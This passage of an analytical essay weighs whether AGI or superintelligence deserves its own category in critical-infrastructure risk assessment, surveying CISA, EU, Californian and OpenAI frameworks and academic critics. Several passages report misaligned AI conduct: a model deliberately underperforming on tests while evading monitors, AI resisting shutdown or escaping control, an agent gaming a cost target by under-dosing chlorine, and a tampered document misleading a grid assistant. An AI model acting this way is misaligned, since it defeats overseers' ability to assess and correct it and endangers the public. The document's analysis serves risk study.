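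The guidelines have lost some of their official backing. DHS wrote them under the October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation also ended the order's requirement for yearly sector assessments. But the guidelines were never binding, so operators can still use them.

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA and its Australian counterpart, published more detailed advice on AI near physical equipment, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It describes where AI sits in a plant using the Purdue Model, a standard way of dividing an industrial network into levels. Sensors and motors are at level 0, the controllers that run them are at level 1, supervisory systems are at levels 2 and 3, and office networks are at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically work at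 levels 0 to 3. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes with data exported from the plant.

Much of the advice from CISA and its partners concerns access and human intervention. They want operators to keep an inventory of AI components and anything that depends on them. They prefer systems that push data out of the plant's network to those that let an AI reach into it. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, and to set thresholds at which the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control. This advice would apply to both the narrow controller and the agent.

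The inventory could be hard to keep because some vendors now sell industrial devices with AI already built in, and some of those devices need an internet connection to work. A utility could buy one and get an AI system that nobody there had decided to install. The agencies therefore tell operators to demand details of any embedded AI and the ability to turn it off.

In one respect the principles do depend on the kind of model. The agencies write that operators should almost certainly not let AI such as LLMs make safety decisions, because it may be unreliable and can invent plausible falsehoods. An assessment based strictly on function and access would cover only what the model controlled and how often it was wrong. But the agencies worry that LLMs aren't dependable enough, whereas people who want an AGI category fear systems that are too capable. If LLMs became more dependable, this reason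 for keeping them away from safety controls would weaken, and operators might give them more access.

The principles are voluntary. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's web page presenting them, *Joint guidance on principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence*, was still online in August 2026. The Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) also released guidance on AI agents on 1 May 2026. It was their first joint cybersecurity guidance specifically on agents, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's client note *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

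In announcing the guidance, CISA (2026) named privilege escalation, in which a system gains permissions that nobody meant to give it, as one of the risks. This complicates an assessment that starts from access, because the agent may end up with permissions that are not on the assessor's list. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, recommends giving agents as few permissions as possible, separating networks and monitoring continuously. Separating networks helps most here, because it limits what an agent can reach even after it has gained extra permissions.

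### The EU's high-risk rule

The European Union's AI Act takes a version of this approach. It classes some systems as high-risk because of their use, including AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), before a firm puts such a system on the market, it must assess and reduce the system's risks, make its results traceable and provide for human oversight.

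Under the EU AI Act's rule for critical infrastructure, a narrow controller and a general-purpose agent would both be high-risk if they served as safety components at a water plant. Neither would fall under that rule if it only drafted the utility's newsletter. But the Act doesn't rely on function alone, since it has separate rules for the systemic risks of the most advanced general-purpose models.

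The Act has been in force since August 2024, but its high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026, don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

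There is little evidence yet on whether assessing AI by its function and access makes infrastructure safer, because the US guidance is voluntary and nobody has had to comply with the EU duties. Agencies can at least manage the first step, which is to list how a sector uses AI or might use it. GAO found that all 17 of the first US sector assessments did this, although they fell short in other respects.

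### The sceptics' case against AGI as a basis for policy

Some sceptics go further and argue that AGI is a poor basis for any policy. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, calls AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance" in the subtitle of *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). He argues that the idea depends on three mistaken assumptions: that machine intelligence can become general without limit, that machines will have desires and an urge to preserve themselves, and that superior intelligence will give them physical power.

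Mueller's point about physical power is the most useful one for infrastructure. A system that knows how to wreck a substation still needs a connection to its controls or a person willing to go there. Much infrastructure is already connected, so the point is a reason to examine those connections rather than to assume the danger is small.

His point about desires is less convincing, because an AI could do harm without wanting anything. If a water utility told an agent to cut chemical costs and checked only the bill, the agent might add too little chlorine to keep the water safe.

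In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society as much as electricity did, but over decades. They argue that after a capability is invented, firms still have to build products with it and organisations have to change how they work, which is especially slow where mistakes can kill people. They also distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change the world, and think people can limit power without limiting intelligence. They propose restricted permissions, monitoring, and circuit breakers that stop a process when it leaves its normal range, all of which are familiar to safety engineers.

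Narayanan and Kapoor also think policies designed for superintelligence could do harm. If governments allowed only a few trusted companies to build advanced AI, many services would depend on those companies, and a flaw in one model could affect all those services. Officials who had a risk register entry for superintelligence might well choose such restrictions as its safeguards, though the entry wouldn't impose them by itself.

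The weakest part of their case, as it applies to infrastructure, is the expectation of slow adoption. In its May 2026 announcement, CISA said that organisations were increasingly putting AI agents into "mission-critical environments". It gave no figures, so the change may be modest, but an assessor shouldn't count on caution to keep agents out of control rooms for decades. The argument for restricted permissions doesn't depend on slow adoption, and if anything, faster adoption makes those restrictions more urgent.

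*Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, a Tech Policy Press essay by one of the people behind a research paper against making AGI the goal of AI research, describes six "traps". The first is an illusion of consensus about the term. The essay urges policymakers to be doubly suspicious when industry promotes a policy centred on AGI as if AGI were bound to be in the public interest. That's sensible advice about subsidies for building AGI, but it's a weaker argument against a risk category, which treats AGI as a danger, although whoever wrote the category would still have to define AGI.

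### Catastrophe without superintelligence

The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that even an existential catastrophe, by which she means human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover, could happen without superintelligence. If she is right, the case against a separate category applies to the worst outcomes as well as to everyday failures.

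"Two Types of AI Existential Risk: Decisive and Accumulative" contrasts two routes to existential catastrophe. On the usual, "decisive" route, a superintelligence with the wrong goal causes an abrupt disaster that spreads through every system it can reach. On the "accumulative" route, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions over years. Each disruption leaves institutions, markets and networks a little weaker, until a shock they could once have absorbed brings them down together.

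Kasirzadeh illustrates the second route with a thought experiment set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have ruined public debate, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals routinely break into household devices, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids and communications. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, people riot, and failing AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

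In this scenario, an attack on infrastructure becomes a catastrophe because of earlier damage, and no single AI has to be more intelligent than people. If that's possible, a risk register that reserved its gravest entry for superintelligence would cover only one route to catastrophe. Kasirzadeh similarly worries that separate schemes for social, catastrophic and existential risks leave blind spots where danger can build up.

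A thought experiment can't show that the accumulative route is likely, and she wants researchers to test it with simulations. One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. That explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent, and the world recovered from the pandemic's disruption. Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. She thinks governments could watch for warning signs and critical thresholds, but doesn't say where those thresholds would be.

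Kasirzadeh's argument is also a problem for the function-and-access approach, because a regulator could examine a thousand AI systems individually, find each acceptable, and miss the weakness they create together. For example, every water company in a region might let its staff forget how to dose chemicals by hand because each assumed it could borrow people from the others. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators track risks across banks. For superintelligence, she would add central controls similar to those on nuclear weapons. She therefore supports closer monitoring of ordinary AI but would keep special treatment for superintelligence.

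### AI that the operator never installed

The main objection to assessing AI by function and access is that an operator can only list the systems it has. Suppose an agent running in a foreign data centre attacks a water plant. The agent has no function or authorized access at the plant, so the plant's AI inventory would not include it. The method would therefore miss the kind of attacker that most worries people about AGI, though it would work well for an AI system that controls the plant's chlorine dosing.

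Utilities have always had to plan for outside attackers, and they do it by asking how an outsider could get in rather than by listing every possible intruder. CISA's category for attacks using AI already includes outsiders with AI tools. An AI agent in a foreign data centre would also need a way in, such as a vendor's remote connection, a stolen password or a technician who opens the wrong email. To assess the risk from an AI outside the plant, an assessor can therefore start with the controls and ask what can reach them. Closing the vendor's connection would stop any attacker who needed it, whether human or AI.

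CISA's definition of attacks using AI, as GAO gives it, covers "the use of AI", so an AI acting by itself doesn't quite fit. CISA could extend the definition to attacks that no person is directing, and it wouldn't have to define AGI to do so.

The reply is strongest on vulnerability and consequence, because the utility can examine its own connections and work out what would happen if someone misused them. It's weaker on threat. The utility put the chance of a serious attack at 10% a year, and it can't tell from a list of connections how much that figure should rise if AI systems start attacking on their own. A separate entry for AGI wouldn't provide that estimate either.

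## Two intermediate views: superintelligence alone, or thresholds of dangerous capability

Some analysts think AGI is too vague to use but still want assessments to consider how capable an AI system is. Some of them would keep only superintelligence as a category. Others would drop both labels and require safeguards when tests show that a model has a particular dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computers without help.

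### Keeping superintelligence and dropping AGI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for keeping only superintelligence as a risk category. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper is about national security and compares advanced AI to nuclear weapons.

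They object to AGI as a category because AI's abilities develop unevenly. In 2024, models could solve complex physics problems but couldn't reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry". A future system might do much of the economy's work before it could fold clothes. So there will be no clear day on which AGI arrives, and a government that waited for one could wait too long. A system that couldn't drive a car would fail some definitions of AGI but might still be able to attack a power grid.

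Hendrycks and his co-authors would base policy on three abilities instead:

- highly sophisticated cyberattack
- expert-level virology, which could help someone engineer a pathogen
- fully autonomous AI research and development

They expect superintelligence to come from the third. Suppose a developer builds an AI that matches the world's best AI researchers and works 100 times as fast as a person, then runs 10,000 copies of it. In theory, the copies could do the work of a million researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues don't count on anything near a millionfold gain, but they note that even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI progress into a year. They call this process an "intelligence recursion" because each generation of AI designs the next.

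They see two dangers in a recursion that other AI doesn't pose to the same degree. Engineers usually make a technology safe by testing it, watching it fail and fixing it, but nobody could safely do that in the later stages of a recursion, because one failure might leave people unable to regain control. The second danger is that a government that did keep control could speed up every kind of military research at once and dominate its rivals.

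Hendrycks and colleagues think rival states would sabotage such a project before it got that far. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In their example of how a conflict might escalate, states begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, and then to physical attacks on the same targets. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing how states may behave, not urging anyone to attack.

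If they're right, a power company could become a military target because of one customer's data centre. The threat would depend on whether a foreign government believed that the customer was close to building superintelligence, and it would exist before any superintelligence did. A list of the AI systems at the power plant wouldn't reveal it. The company could still record the threat under sabotage by hostile states, but to estimate it, someone would have to know what the data centre was for.

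### Is superintelligence any less vague?

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". They give no figure for "vastly" or "nearly all". In an appendix they write "virtually all tasks", leaving out "cognitive". By that wording, a system that surpassed every scientist and hacker but couldn't fold clothes might not qualify as superintelligence. They find the same problem with AGI.

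They could reply that a vague word can still have clear cases. Nobody can say exactly how high a hill must be to count as a mountain, but Everest is one. AGI is harder to use as a category because today's systems are already borderline cases, which meet one definition but not another. Superintelligence is further from current systems, and fast recursive self-improvement might take AI through the borderline cases in months.

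That reply depends on the recursion being fast. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude by hoping that governments will eventually supervise a slow recursion together, with a low tolerance for risk. AI systems might then spend years in the blurred area while officials argued about whether the systems were superintelligent.

Even with a fast recursion, "superintelligence" would be a poor trigger for action. If officials could be sure the label applied only once a system was far beyond human ability, they would find out too late. Superintelligence is what Hendrycks and colleagues fear most, but they want policy to respond earlier, when AI can do AI research by itself, which is an ability that can be measured.

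Their most detailed examples of attacks on infrastructure don't require superintelligence either. In one, a hacker makes thousands of digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes, and the power surges burn out transformers that can take years to replace. They think that only highly skilled operatives or states can currently carry out such sophisticated attacks, and that AI could give many more people that ability. A risk register that listed superintelligence as the only AI risk would omit this attack. Hendrycks and colleagues would catch it by watching for cyberattack ability, so in practice they too rely on capability thresholds.

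### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability that triggers safeguards when a model reaches it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for its most advanced models, is a detailed example.

OpenAI starts by defining the harm. "Severe harm" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company then looks for ways in which AI could cause it. It tracks an area of ability only if the danger meets five conditions:

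- There is a plausible path from the ability to the harm.
- OpenAI can measure the ability.
- The harm would be severe.
- People could not have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

Three areas met these conditions: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. They nearly match the three abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues would monitor.

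OpenAI then sets two thresholds in each area. A model reaches "High" if it would significantly increase an existing danger, and "Critical" if it could create a kind of danger with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many "hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only the goal.

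The threshold doesn't list which systems are critical. OpenAI warns of catastrophe if someone used such a model to hack "military or industrial systems". Industrial systems would include the controllers at a water plant.

Under one Critical test for AI self-improvement, a model reaches the threshold if it lets OpenAI make a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, and keeps up that pace for several months. A company could use this test to measure the recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues fear, but only after the acceleration had lasted for months.

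OpenAI next tests a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because a determined attacker might get past the refusals. It also gives the model the best available tools. It runs automated tests first, and for each one it has chosen in advance a score that would indicate the model may have reached the threshold. If the results are unclear, experts can try to draw out the ability themselves. OpenAI treats any result as the least that the model can do, since people often find better ways to use a model after its release.

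OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends what to do, and the company's leaders decide. A High model needs safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, because it could do serious damage before release. Some safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and limiting who has access, protect against malicious users. Others, such as restricting the model's permissions and monitoring what it does, protect against the model itself.

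### OpenAI's first Critical model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in an unreleased model called Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, its first model at that level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

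At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities. It also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as automated filters and account monitoring, have to catch the forbidden requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

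The threshold led to action within weeks, and nobody had to decide whether Astra was an AGI. But OpenAI's 2025 rules were stricter than this history might suggest, because they said the company would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. In September, OpenAI reported a series of partial pauses and delays, after which it had judged Astra's safeguards sufficient. It described those safeguards in some detail but did not set out a general standard for the next Critical model.

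An infrastructure operator can't infer from the designation how well Astra could attack its particular equipment. The expert tests that OpenAI described involved a web browser and an operating system, not pump controllers. The result still matters to the many plants that run control software on ordinary operating systems.

### Thresholds in European and Californian law

The EU AI Act has separate rules for the most advanced general-purpose models. These rules address "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the models' high-impact capabilities. A voluntary Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply, lists four such risks, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The drafters considered features such as how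 fast the harm would occur, whether it would cascade and whether it could be reversed.

Infrastructure appears mainly as a target, not as a separate item on the list. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties in Europe and California, includes large attacks "on critical systems" in cyber offence. It divides cyber ability into three tiers, and the top tier repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word.

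The top tier for loss of control is close to a definition of superintelligence. A model reaches it if it is "superior to the most expert humans in executing most complex projects", can work alone for long periods and can evade monitoring. A developer can test for cyberattack ability without asking how general a model is, but generality is much harder to ignore when the danger comes from the model being better than people at almost everything. OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, apart from those for AI self-improvement.

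California's SB 53, a 2025 law, starts from the harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of a few listed things. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes these as expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or other crime without meaningful human involvement, and escape from the control of a developer or user. (The law identifies the models it covers by the computing power used to train them.)

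The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing these risks and to send summaries of some risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to CalMatters. It leaves developers to set their own capability thresholds.

| | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Large-scale harm, with no single figure | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
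| Dangers | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | Cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human involvement, escape from control |
| Who writes the capability threshold | OpenAI | The developer | The developer |

If an AI agent attacked a power grid by itself and did $2 billion of damage to equipment, the attack would fit SB 53's definition. If a hacker closely directed the same model through the same attack, it apparently wouldn't, because a person was involved throughout. CISA's category of attacks using AI covers the hacker's attack but doesn't quite fit an AI acting alone, while OpenAI's framework covers both.

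The dollar thresholds also exclude a lot of serious harm. The water utility's estimate of $500 million in harm from an attack on its treatment controls is half of SB 53's threshold and a tiny fraction of OpenAI's. Such an attack could ruin the utility without counting as catastrophic under either definition, unless it also hurt enough people.

### Developers grade their own models

OpenAI sets the thresholds for its models, runs most of the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. It promises independent testing of a model's abilities only in some cases, and only "when available and feasible". A company that has spent heavily on a model has a reason to find that the model is safe to release.

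An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the company doesn't state how sure it must be that a safeguard works, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the rival, but the rival's safeguards might be very weak.

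Astra is some evidence on the other side, because it shows that self-assessment can produce an inconvenient answer. OpenAI gave the model its most serious rating, Critical, delayed parts of the model's development and limited its use. But this is only one case, and customers also learn from a Critical rating that the model is unusually powerful.

Independent examiners could reduce the conflict of interest, but they too might be fooled if a future model deliberately did badly in tests without being instructed to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately do badly in tests without its monitors noticing. Testers had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so this isn't evidence that Astra hid its abilities in ordinary tests.

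OpenAI partly addresses this by treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the company can't rule that out. This helps if the results are close to the threshold, but if a model hid most of its ability, nobody would have a reason to suspect that it was close.

Hendrycks and colleagues raise a further difficulty for plans to stop development when a model reaches a dangerous threshold. Armed forces want AI that can hack, and no government can yet verify that its rivals have stopped. This is a serious problem for an international pause, but less serious for a threshold that only triggers safeguards, because a company can protect a model from theft and misuse whatever its rivals do.

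### A threshold doesn't measure a plant's exposure

After OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the danger to a water plant still depended on that plant's own connections, software and staff. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing for policymakers from the Federation of American Scientists, makes the general point that analysts often need to study the whole system of people and machines, not the AI model alone.

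Suppose the water utility has two plants, and its original estimate of $10 million a year in expected loss applies to each. The first plant's controls have no outside connection. At the second, a vendor connects remotely through software that nobody has updated for years. Then a model that is good at finding unknown flaws becomes available to attackers. Say that an attack's chance of success rises from 20% to 22% at the first plant and to 50% at the second:

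First plant: 10% × 22% × $500 million = $11 million a year

Second plant: 10% × 50% × $500 million = $25 million a year

The same model raised the expected loss by $1 million at one plant and $15 million at the other. The developer couldn't have worked this out because it didn't know about the vendor's connection.

Old software is a common problem for infrastructure operators. Hendrycks and colleagues note that operators sometimes leave flaws unfixed for years because they can't interrupt service or because the software's maker has gone out of business. A browser company can use a model like Astra to find a flaw and release a fix within days, but a water plant that learns of a flaw in its controls might be unable to fix it until the next planned shutdown.

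Supporters of thresholds can answer that the developer was never supposed to assess the plant, but that its announcement can prompt the utility to recheck its own figures. The Federation of American Scientists similarly recommends stricter rules for highly capable models and separate attention to how organisations use them.

For this to work, someone has to pass useful information from developers to operators. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes risk management as less mature outside the companies that build frontier models. California's Office of Emergency Services could be one channel, since it will receive risk summaries from developers and already deals with disasters that affect utilities. A useful warning would also need to include who can use the model. If only a few trusted testers have access to its most dangerous abilities, the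 threat to a utility may barely change until someone steals the model or another developer releases a similar one.

### Dangers that aren't on the list

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it can measure the ability behind it. That makes sense for a testing programme, but it leaves some of the dangers people most associate with superintelligence in a group called Research Categories, which don't have High and Critical thresholds of their own. These dangers include the ability to act for long periods without human direction, to copy itself and resist shutdown, and to undermine safeguards. OpenAI promises to study them, and some findings can lead to extra safeguards.

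A developer can also drop a danger from its list. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 because it didn't fit the company's new definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that society as a whole had to respond to persuasive AI but didn't think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. Persuasion matters for infrastructure because a model that could talk a technician into opening a remote connection wouldn't need to find a flaw in the software.

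Harmful manipulation returned in OpenAI's 2026 document because the EU Code requires developers to consider it. One body's list can therefore correct an omission in another's. But listing a danger doesn't mean that anyone knows how to test for it, and OpenAI still calls its approach to manipulation exploratory.

Developers can also commit to looking for risks beyond those listed. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a developer's policy hosted by the evaluation organisation METR, commits the company to assessing the EU's four risks and identifying any others a model might pose. This is better than a closed list, but the company would have to recognise a new danger before it could set a threshold for it.

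Slow dangers are especially likely to be missed. OpenAI's condition that harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy would probably exclude the gradual loss of manual skills at a water company. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about this kind of decline, and describe a future in which people depend so heavily on AI to run infrastructure that switching it off would cause a collapse. Checking AI systems for their three abilities would not reveal this danger, because many ordinary systems could together create that dependence.

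*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests describing dangers by their features instead of using only fixed categories. An assessor might ask whether the harm was deliberate or accidental, whether one AI or several caused it, and whether it came from a simple chain of events or a feedback loop. Combining the answers can reveal cases that nobody has listed. An accident involving several AI systems and a feedback loop, for example, might begin with agents at a dozen companies that all buy electricity when the price falls. If they turned on heavy equipment in the same minute, they could overload part of the grid. Each agent might be far below every capability threshold, so an assessor would have to study how they behaved together.

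## Do more general systems change the kind of infrastructure risk or only its size?

When AI tools raised the water utility's expected loss from $10 million to $30 million a year, the ordinary method still worked with larger inputs. A risk differs in kind if that method gives a wrong answer even when its inputs are all fair estimates. The assessor might then rank two dangers in the wrong order, buy the wrong safeguard, or calculate a total that is far too low.

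By this test, a bigger or faster attack is a new kind of risk only if its size or speed breaks an assumption in the ordinary method. People who want a separate category for AGI make three claims that could pass the test: AI could hit many services at great speed, it could have aims of its own, and it could defeat recovery plans. But the ordinary method had faults long before anyone worried about AGI, so when it gives a wrong answer, it also matters whether more general AI caused the error.

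### Attackers who look before they choose

In 2008, the US Department of Homeland Security was using methods based on the formula threat × vulnerability × consequence to decide which infrastructure to protect from terrorists. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula ignores connections between its three parts. Attackers look for weakly defended targets, so the threat to a plant depends partly on its vulnerability. Estimating each part separately and multiplying them can therefore give the wrong result.

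The water utility can serve as an example, with invented figures. Say that outside contractors have remote access to the plant for half the year. An attack during those months succeeds 40% of the time, and an attack in the other months always fails. The average is 20%, which is the figure in the utility's register. If attacks come at random times, the expected loss is the familiar $10 million a year. But an attacker who waits until the contractors are connected faces the weaker defences every time:

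10% × 40% × $500 million = $20 million a year

The plant is the same and the assessor's average was correct, but the answer is half what it should be. The assessor could instead estimate the chance of success at the moment of attack. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) points out that this chance depends on how patient the attacker is, which the formula leaves out.

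An attacker, unlike an earthquake, can also learn of the assessment and make it wrong. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender has probably prepared for them, avoids the bottom two because they would probably fail, and carries out the one in the middle.

Their most useful example concerns what the attacker can find out. He can carry out only one of two plans, which might target different cities. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an unprotected city. The defender can protect one city heavily, cutting deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, cutting deaths in either to 200,000.

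If the attacker has to guess, he will choose B, and the defender should put everything into protecting B. That saves an expected 540,000 lives, against 480,000 for protecting both. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, he will drop it 40% of the time and try A:

Protect B heavily: 60% × 900,000 = 540,000 lives saved

Protect both lightly: (60% × 800,000) + (40% × 30% × 800,000) = 576,000 lives saved

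Protecting both cities is now better, although neither plan's initial chance of success has changed. The right defence depends on how much the attacker can learn before acting.

AI makes that kind of learning easier. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) warns that attackers are using AI-written scripts against industrial controllers at American sites, including water and energy facilities. The five agencies think the attackers are studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. If many attackers can check a plan before they try it, utilities that concentrate their defences on the most likely target may be making a mistake. That would be a change in the kind of risk. But the attackers in the advisory use AI to write scripts, which doesn't require AGI. Cox's criticism is therefore a good reason to change the method,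 but not to add an AGI category.

An assessor can keep the three parts of the formula without multiplying them. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) judged it "philosophically suitable" to treat risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. That function doesn't have to be a product, so an assessor could let the threat rise as a plant's defences get weaker.

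Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is more sceptical. In a June 2026 speech covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK CNI, NCSC Warns*, he told company boards that listing cyber security in a risk register is often the wrong approach. He prefers to call it a contest, because a register encourages executives to think they will eventually get the problem under control. His warning about complacency is fair, but a utility that treats cyber security as a contest still has to decide which pump station to protect first.

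Cox suggests a two-level model in which the defender works out how an attacker would respond to each possible defence, then chooses the one that leaves the least harm after that response. This requires knowing what the attacker wants, which nobody could specify for an AI with unknown aims.

Brown and Cox offer a fallback that doesn't require knowing the attacker's motives. The defender lists the attacks that can't be ruled out and picks the defence with the least bad worst case. In their example, lightly protecting both cities limits deaths to 200,000 whichever one the attacker chooses, while protecting only city B could leave a million dead in the other. An AI with unknown aims would therefore defeat the method that relies on motives but not this one, provided that the defender's list of possible attacks was complete.

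### One cause, several failures

Assessors can also go wrong when they combine results from several utilities. In the earlier example of water, power and payments, a single AI attacker was behind every loss, but a much smaller overlap is enough. As an illustration, take three utilities that each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same year is:

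1% × 1% × 1% = 0.0001%, or one in a million

Now say that a tenth of each utility's failures come from one shared cause that always brings down all three. Each utility still has a 1% chance of failing, made up of about 0.9% from its own problems and 0.1% from the shared cause. The chance of losing all three is now:

0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9% × 0.9%) ≈ 0.1%, or one in a thousand

A failure of all three utilities at once has become a thousand times more likely. Even if only one failure in a hundred had a shared cause, the chance of losing all three would still be about one in 10,000. Better data from each utility wouldn't fix the national estimate, because the missing information is about what the utilities have in common.

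Ordinary software can cause failures in several sectors at once. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software for Windows. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and some American emergency call centres lost service. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days. The outage involved no attacker and did not require advanced AI. Someone assessing airlines, hospitals and call centres separately would have had little reason to expect them to fail on the same morning.

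General-purpose AI could make it more common for failures in different sectors to share a cause. A grid operator's load forecaster and a hospital's X-ray reader are usually different narrow models from different suppliers, so a fault in one is unlikely to affect the other. If both organisations replaced them with the same general-purpose model, a bad update could disrupt the grid and the hospital together. Generality changes the risk here, but today's chatbots are already general enough to create this shared dependence.

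Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and three colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, make a similar point in *SoK* (August 2026), a review of 226 sources on advanced AI and infrastructure security. They divide risks into those AI inherits from older technology, those AI makes worse, and those that are new. They put shared models in the second group, calling them "not a wholly new class of dependency risk".

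They think the new risks come mostly from speed and delegated decisions. They argue that physical failures take hours to spread between services, which gives operators time to respond, while AI systems could pass bad decisions to one another faster than people could step in. This contrast is too simple, since an overloaded power line can make neighbouring lines fail in seconds. It is more convincing for services such as water supply, where operators have relied on that time to respond.

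To illustrate how such a failure might spread, Thapa and colleagues imagine an AI assistant at a grid operator. An attacker tampers with a document that the assistant reads, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe change to the grid. A tired human operator accepts it, and other software reuses the same bad information, which strains neighbouring systems. CISA would correctly call this an attack targeting AI, but to prevent it, an assessor would also need to know why one bad document affected several systems.

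There is little evidence about how often anything like this happens. Of the review's 226 sources, 157 concern the new abilities that AI gives attackers and defenders, and only 23 concern how failures spread between systems. These figures measure what researchers have written about, not how common each problem is. The review also excludes speculative work that describes no concrete way AI could damage infrastructure, so it provides little evidence about superintelligence either way.

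### What AI has done to simulated networks

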